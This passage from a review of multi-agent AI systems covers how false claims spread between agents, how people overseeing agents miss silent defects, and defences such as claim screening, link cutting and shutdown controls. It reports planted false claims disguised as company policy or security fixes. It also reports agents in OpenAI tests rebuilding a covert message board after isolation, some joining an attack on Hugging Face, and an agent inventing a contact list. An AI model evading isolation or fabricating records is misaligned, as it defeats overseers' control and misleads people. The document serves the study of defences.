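These results may not carry over to other teams, because the test runs came from the same three frameworks as the training runs and many of the errors were planted. On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentForesight found the right step 57.7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 38.1 percent. Those percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, which would make sense if each model was scored only on the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight's alarms were more often right, but it didn't find more errors overall.

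The researchers don't break their results down by topology either. This kind of monitor needs the team's messages in the order they were sent. That order is easy to get from a pipeline or a group chat, but it would be harder to get from a thousand agents working in parallel, whose messages don't form a single sequence.

### How well do people check?

Even when an alarm works well, a person still has to judge whether something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do this with a single coding agent. Each of 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two failed a visible test, and two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the visible tests but broke a requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

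Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was hardly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal which reviews had failed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of the checks couldn't have exposed the problem.

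| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Any extra check | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it this way | 26 |

The other two fixes came from more general checks. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund revealed the error, because the balance should have come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work didn't necessarily reveal it.

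Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, and participants spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) as on those they missed (5.8). Visible failures may also keep people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the effect may be much smaller.

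If it is real, it complicates the case for the flat team in Zhou and colleagues' study. The extra link removed most of the failures that raised a warning but left those that raised none, so the team's overseers would get fewer reminders to look closely.

The closest study that used a multi-agent system is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which people judged whether a system that operates a computer had done its task correctly. They missed small but important errors in its long logs and tended to trust a result when the overall process looked reasonable. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The experiment changed the interface but not how the agents were connected, so it can't show which structures make failures easier to notice and trace.

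Reviewers' accuracy also determines how much they have to review. Suppose a team gets 70 percent of cases right, the target is 76 percent, and reviewers receive a random share of the cases. If reviewers get 90 percent of those right, they must review 30 percent of all cases to reach the target. If they get 80 percent right, they must review 60 percent.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculates this for 496 deployment policies for enterprise agents, which decide case by case when to call in a person. Lowering the assumed accuracy of reviewers from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3 percent. At 80 percent accuracy, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not using the agent. The analysis doesn't deal with teams in particular.

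Review at the leading AI companies is far below such levels. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's voluntary reports imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding runs for review. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These companies are looking for dangerous behaviour rather than checking each result, but at this scale a person can notice a failure only if a program or agent has already picked it out.

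### Is the hub a good place to watch?

A hub seems the obvious place for a person with little time to monitor a team. In the six-agent star, every message passes through A1, so someone who follows A1 can see everything the other five send. The hub can also condense their work into one report and flag anything that looks odd. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes teams built this way, with supervising agents that stand between people and worker agents and can halt the work when something crosses a threshold.

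A busy overseer reads A1's report but not the messages behind it. Suppose A2 writes, "The table is blurred, but the loss appears to be 38 percent," and A1 reports, "Leaks account for 38 percent of supply." The overseer then has no reason to ask for the table. Summaries lose this kind of warning, as GPT-4o's did in the LaunderBench experiment.

The results by structure don't favour the hub either. The hierarchical team in Zhou and colleagues' study failed silently about as often as the pipeline, though its supervisor had only one worker. In Liu and colleagues' logs, verification was the characteristic weakness of hub teams, so an overseer who relies on the hub's checks may be relying on the part most likely to fail. In the sepsis experiment, the manager had access to the whole project, but this didn't protect its team.

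Bisconti and colleagues object more generally that a supervising agent that runs on the same kind of model as its workers can share their biases, and that several supervisors can fail together. They recommend different kinds of oversight signals, more than one path for observing the workers, and separate authority for different supervisors. They did not test their argument experimentally, but it agrees with the measured error correlations between copies of one model.

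The single place where an overseer watches a team's messages doesn't have to be an agent. A group chat keeps every message in one log, and so does a blackboard if the software stores old versions. The gateway around Anthropic's thousand agents carried all their traffic without rewording any of it. In each case, an overseer or a monitoring program can see the workers' own words, which a hub's report doesn't provide, but the record is far too long to read in full.

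Such a record is also easier to keep when one organisation runs the whole team. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation's control no longer extends to the whole system once its agents work with other organisations' agents. If A2 belonged to a contractor, someone tracing a failure from A6 back to the table might get no further than the contractor's last message, whatever the topology.

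The participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* wanted a high-level overview from which they could open the details. A hub could supply the overview and the raw log could supply the details, if each claim in the hub's report linked to the message it came from. An overseer could then click from "38 percent" to A2's section, and from there to the table. Nobody has tested whether people who oversee a team would follow such links, and the participants who checked the coding agent often stopped checking when the evidence looked fine.

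## How can a spreading failure be stopped?

Operators usually have to act on every agent an error has reached to stop it spreading, because other agents have already read it by the time somebody notices. Operators can screen messages, cut links, pause agents or shut down the whole team. Broader measures stop more of the spread but also interrupt more sound work. Records of which agents read which messages reduce this disruption by showing which agents can safely continue.

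### Screening claims before they spread

The defence that Xie and colleagues built leaves the topology unchanged and inspects each message on its way to the next agent. This "governance layer" works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims that can each be checked separately.
2. Software compares each claim with a lineage graph, a record of earlier claims that stores who made each one and when, and which other claims support or contradict it.
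3. The claim gets a green label if confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. Depending on the setting, a yellow claim either goes on with a warning tag or gets a full check against a knowledge base.
5. If any claim is red, the layer blocks the message and returns it to its author with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it leaves out the red claims and sends the rest.

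If the record already contains the utility's figure of 18 percent, A2's claim of 38 percent gets a red label and A3 never reads it. If the record contains nothing about leaks, the claim gets a yellow label. The fast setting passes yellow claims on with a warning, so A3 could still use the figure. The balanced setting checks yellow claims only from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide, and the strict setting checks them all.

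Xie and colleagues tested the layer on 60 tasks with a MetaGPT pipeline, an AutoGen mesh and a LangGraph star. In every run they planted a false claim, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the layer with having agents review their own messages before sending them, and with AGrail, a guard that accepts or rejects whole messages.

| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
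|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Governance layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Governance layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Governance layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

These averages include the plain attacks, which mostly fail even without a defence. Against the disguised attacks alone, the layer kept the final result clean in 86 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the setting, compared with about 6 percent for self-review and about 2 percent for undefended teams. Results were worst in the star topology, where the fast setting stopped only 58 percent of the attacks disguised as company policy.

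Every run contained an attack, so the experiment did not directly measure the rate of false alarms. The high share of usable results suggests that the layer seldom ruined a run by blocking sound claims, something AGrail apparently did. In a separate test, the small model that assigns the green labels wrongly passed 2.3 percent of unsupported claims. It was also overcautious, which mostly leads to extra checking. The published percentages fit a test set of 52 claims in which the model recognised only four of the eight that deserved a green label.

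Detecting errors without blocking them did little to stop their spread. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step from the strict setting, only 3 percent of runs ended clean, although the layer still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

They also refitted their model of adoption to two of the protected teams. In the AutoGen mesh, the fitted transmission probability β fell from 0.26 to 0.05. Final coverage fell from 76 percent to 17 percent with the fast setting and 8 percent with the strict one. But βρ(A) was still larger than δ, so the model still predicts growth, though at a slower rate. The layer may therefore protect a short run better than a long one.

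The layer also depends on its record being right. If a faulty check confirmed the 38 percent figure, the layer would give later repetitions green labels and block A1's correct figure of 18 percent.

### Keeping a route to the original source

Screening can remove a false claim, but it can't supply evidence that never arrived. In 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two protections against damaged communication. Execution-side protection resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

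Of 106 runs that failed without protection, execution-side protection rescued 72 and evidence protection rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Execution-side protection, which resends messages and ignores duplicates, raised success from 0 to 100 percent when messages got lost or arrived twice, but did little for bad evidence. Evidence protection, which checks evidence and refetches it, raised success from 55.6 to 100 percent when part of the evidence was missing, and from 50 to 100 percent when the evidence belonged to the wrong item. The split depends on which faults the researchers planted, so it doesn't show which protection a real team needs more.

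Resending a request can carry out the action twice, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of long-running agents. If an agent orders a repair and gets no reply, the order may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Checking with the service whether the first request went through is safer than retrying blindly. An agent restored from a saved state may also word its request slightly differently, so that the server treats it as a new one.

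Protecting the evidence was no longer enough when Zhou and colleagues let the same fault affect more than one route. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with neither protection and with both. As before, the flat team is a pipeline with one extra link for the evidence.

| What the fault altered | Pipeline, without → with | Flat team, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
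| The first handoff and every refetched copy | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route the evidence could take | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

This suggests that designers should give whoever makes the final decision a route to the original source that doesn't pass through the agents or messages in doubt. In the water pipeline, A6 would need to be able to open the utility's records, because asking A4 or A5 to resend its section would only produce another copy of the error. Access to the records doesn't help if they contain the misprint themselves.

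Such a route needn't add much work if agents use it only when a check fails. Compared with refetching the evidence every time, this saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13 to 15 percent of the total, without lowering success.

### Cutting links after others have read the error

Cutting a suspect agent's links, as G-Safeguard does, prevents new exposure but doesn't change what other agents have already read. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared dealing with only the original attackers to also dealing with the agents those attackers had misled. When they dealt with only the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11 percent higher for false memories and 30 percent higher for malicious tool output.

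INFA-Guard therefore replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent, but has a language model rewrite the replies of misled agents. This keeps the communication graph intact. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks through tools succeeded 67.5 percent of the time without a defence, 13.1 percent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 percent with INFA-Guard. Replacement works best when the agents are interchangeable. If only A2 reads the table of leaks and the system replaces it with a copy of A5, which is an editor, no agent is left to read the table.

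*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared places to cut off a spreading failure. Its software records which agent has read which output. When an alarm flags a faulty output, the software uses this record to find everything built on it. The researchers ran the same faults under different rules and counted the runs in which no protected action, such as a command to a device, relied on the faulty data after the alarm.

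| Response to the alarm | Runs with no such action (of 54) | Sound work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's own group | 15 | 99% |
| Block every protected action | 54 | 65% |
| Stop everything planned downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Pause only work that used the faulty data | 54 | 83% |
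| Make the cheapest sufficient cut | 54 | 100% |

The first three responses mostly failed because other agents had already read the faulty data. The next two always worked, but they also stopped agents that hadn't used that data.

To find the least disruptive cut, the software lists the available switches, such as pausing an agent or withdrawing one of its permissions, and gives each a weight based on the sound work it would interrupt. It then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that leaves no path from the affected agents to a protected action. It considers only switches that can take effect in time. With the default settings, the harmful action must be more than 0.45 seconds away.

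These results show what tracing can achieve under good conditions. The researchers supplied alarms that identified the right source, and they used simple programs instead of language models. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 further tests with real models in a building with connected lamps. In those tests, neither of the two tracing methods let a wrong command through after the alarm.

A service that stays running after a cut may still give wrong answers, though. In a long-running home assistant, the least disruptive cut blocked all wrong lamp commands after a late alarm but let the assistant keep talking to users. It gave about 33 wrong answers per run and no right ones, because a false schedule was already in its memory. Pausing the assistant stopped the wrong answers, but it also left users with no answers at all.

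### Shutting down agents and teams

If operators don't know how far an error has spread, they may have to stop more than the evidence requires. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend three controls that act on whole agents. The controls are for cases where an operator stops a supervising agent but the subagents it launched keep running unseen. Reid and colleagues recommend them as good practice and did not test them.

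| Control | What it needs from the team | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive shutdown: stopping an agent also stops every agent it launched | A tree that shows which agent launched which | Peers that nobody in the team launched, and subagents below a broken parent |
| Time limit: each agent stops after a set period | A clock outside the agent | Errors that spread before the limit, or that remain in files |
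| Caps on the number of subagents, their calls and their use of resources | One platform that counts them all | Errors that spread among the permitted agents |

Recursive shutdown follows the tree of which agent launched which, and that tree can differ from the communication topology. If A1 launched the other five agents, a signal from A1 can stop them all, even if they work on a blackboard and never write to A1. If six departments each launched one agent into a group chat, stopping A1 leaves the other five running, and they can still read everything A1 wrote. A time limit would stop them eventually, since it doesn't depend on a message reaching them.

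A shutdown also fails if agents can rebuild the link between them. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents all had credentials for a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but newly started agents had the same access and built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the second board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

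A team can return to a saved state from before the error instead of stopping for good. Zhan and colleagues tried this with LangGraph's built-in rollback. It prevented harmful actions after the alarm in all 18 runs with faulty data, but only 16 percent of the sound work survived without being redone. The teams repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions in the outside world, so the duplication problem recurred on a larger scale.

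Few studies measure recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works covered rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what resources it used.

### Six agents, found after round two

The work needed to recover depends on how far the error has travelled, which can be worked out for the water report. Suppose A2 has written 38 percent before round one. In each round, agents that have received something new read it and write their own text. At the end of round two, an overseer checks the utility's records and finds the mistake. Assume the worst case, in which every agent that read the figure, or a text based on it, has relied on it.

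The table adds a structure with two groups of peers. A1, A2 and A3 all read one another, as do A4, A5 and A6, and the only link between the groups joins A3 and A4.

| Structure | Agents to pause | Outputs to recheck | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A2, A3, A4 | A2's section, A3's draft, A4's recommendation | Whatever A3 and A4 built on the figure; A5 and A6 haven't started |
| Star, A1 as coordinator | All six, A1 first | A2's section, A1's outline, everything written from the outline | Parts of the outline and of every section based on it |
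| Full mesh | All six | Every message since A2's first | Potentially most of both rounds |
| Debate on a full mesh | All six, briefly | Answers from both rounds | The revisions; first answers written before the exchange remain usable |
| Blackboard | All six, until someone replaces the entry | A2's entry and every later one | Entries that used the figure |
| Two groups of three | A1, A2, A3, A4 | All messages in the first group, and A4's text | Most of the first group's work and A4's latest text; A5 and A6 continue |

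The pipeline seems to take the least work to repair partly because its agents have written the least. After two rounds, A5 and A6 haven't written anything, while all six agents in the mesh have written twice. If the overseer had found the mistake only after A6 finished, the team would have had to redo five of the pipeline's six steps.

Recording which earlier claims each claim relies on would shorten most of these lists. If A5 in the mesh wrote about pipe materials and never used the leak figure, its section can stay. Without a record, somebody has to reread the section to check whether it used the figure. The record is least useful in the pipeline, because the order of work already shows which texts could contain the error.

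*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "recovery boundary" for the line between the work a team keeps and the work it redoes. In the pipeline, the boundary lies just before A2's section. The team would withdraw the three affected texts and run A2, A3 and A4 again with the right figure. If A6 had already published the report, the utility would also have to issue a correction.

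Repairing the team also means cleaning up its files. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and later agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. In the water report, a message correcting the figure to 18 percent might likewise fail if the outline still listed 38.

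### Is the hub the best place to cut?

Communication is quickest to cut off in a team with a hub. Pausing A1 in the star ends all communication among the other five agents, whereas splitting a six-agent mesh into two groups of three requires cutting nine links. If two groups are joined by a single link, cutting that link separates them.

Suppose the overseer finds the mistake a round earlier, before A1 has sent its outline and before A4 has read A3's text. In the star, pausing A1 protects A3 to A6, but these four agents have to wait for A1. In the peer groups, cutting the link between A3 and A4 protects only A4 to A6, but they can keep working. Cutting the links between groups is therefore better for a team whose parts can work independently, provided there are few such links and someone notices the error before it crosses.

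Relying on a hub can limit the spread of an error, but not if the error starts in the hub. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in an ordinary worker of a star network, it reached 9.7 percent of the team on LangGraph and 15.9 percent on CrewAI, but an error planted in the hub reached every agent on both.

A faulty hub also can't be relied on to stop the other agents. If A1 crashes, it can't send the order to stop, and if an attacker controls it, it may not pass the order on. An off switch is safer in ordinary software outside the agents, such as the gateway that carried all traffic in the 1,000-agent proof. Zhan and colleagues put their switch on each host computer. The agents don't hold the device passwords, so they can't act unless the software allows it.

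Outside software can become a single point of failure too. Zhan and colleagues' switches are spread across the hosts, but one coordinator collects the records and decides what to cut. When they simulated 63 sites on two computers, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alarm. The coordinator never wrongly declared a failure contained, but it couldn't stop actions whose records hadn't yet arrived. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the record-keeping among several coordinators.

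Another option is to delay actions that can't be undone until the records are up to date. In the water team, the agents could keep drafting, but the software would have to trace what the summary relied on before letting A6 publish it. Somebody also needs the authority to act on the results. Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause the work, withdraw the agent's access to tools and undo actions that haven't taken effect. Within the team, one agent could have a similar duty, like the designated safety lead in the sepsis experiment.
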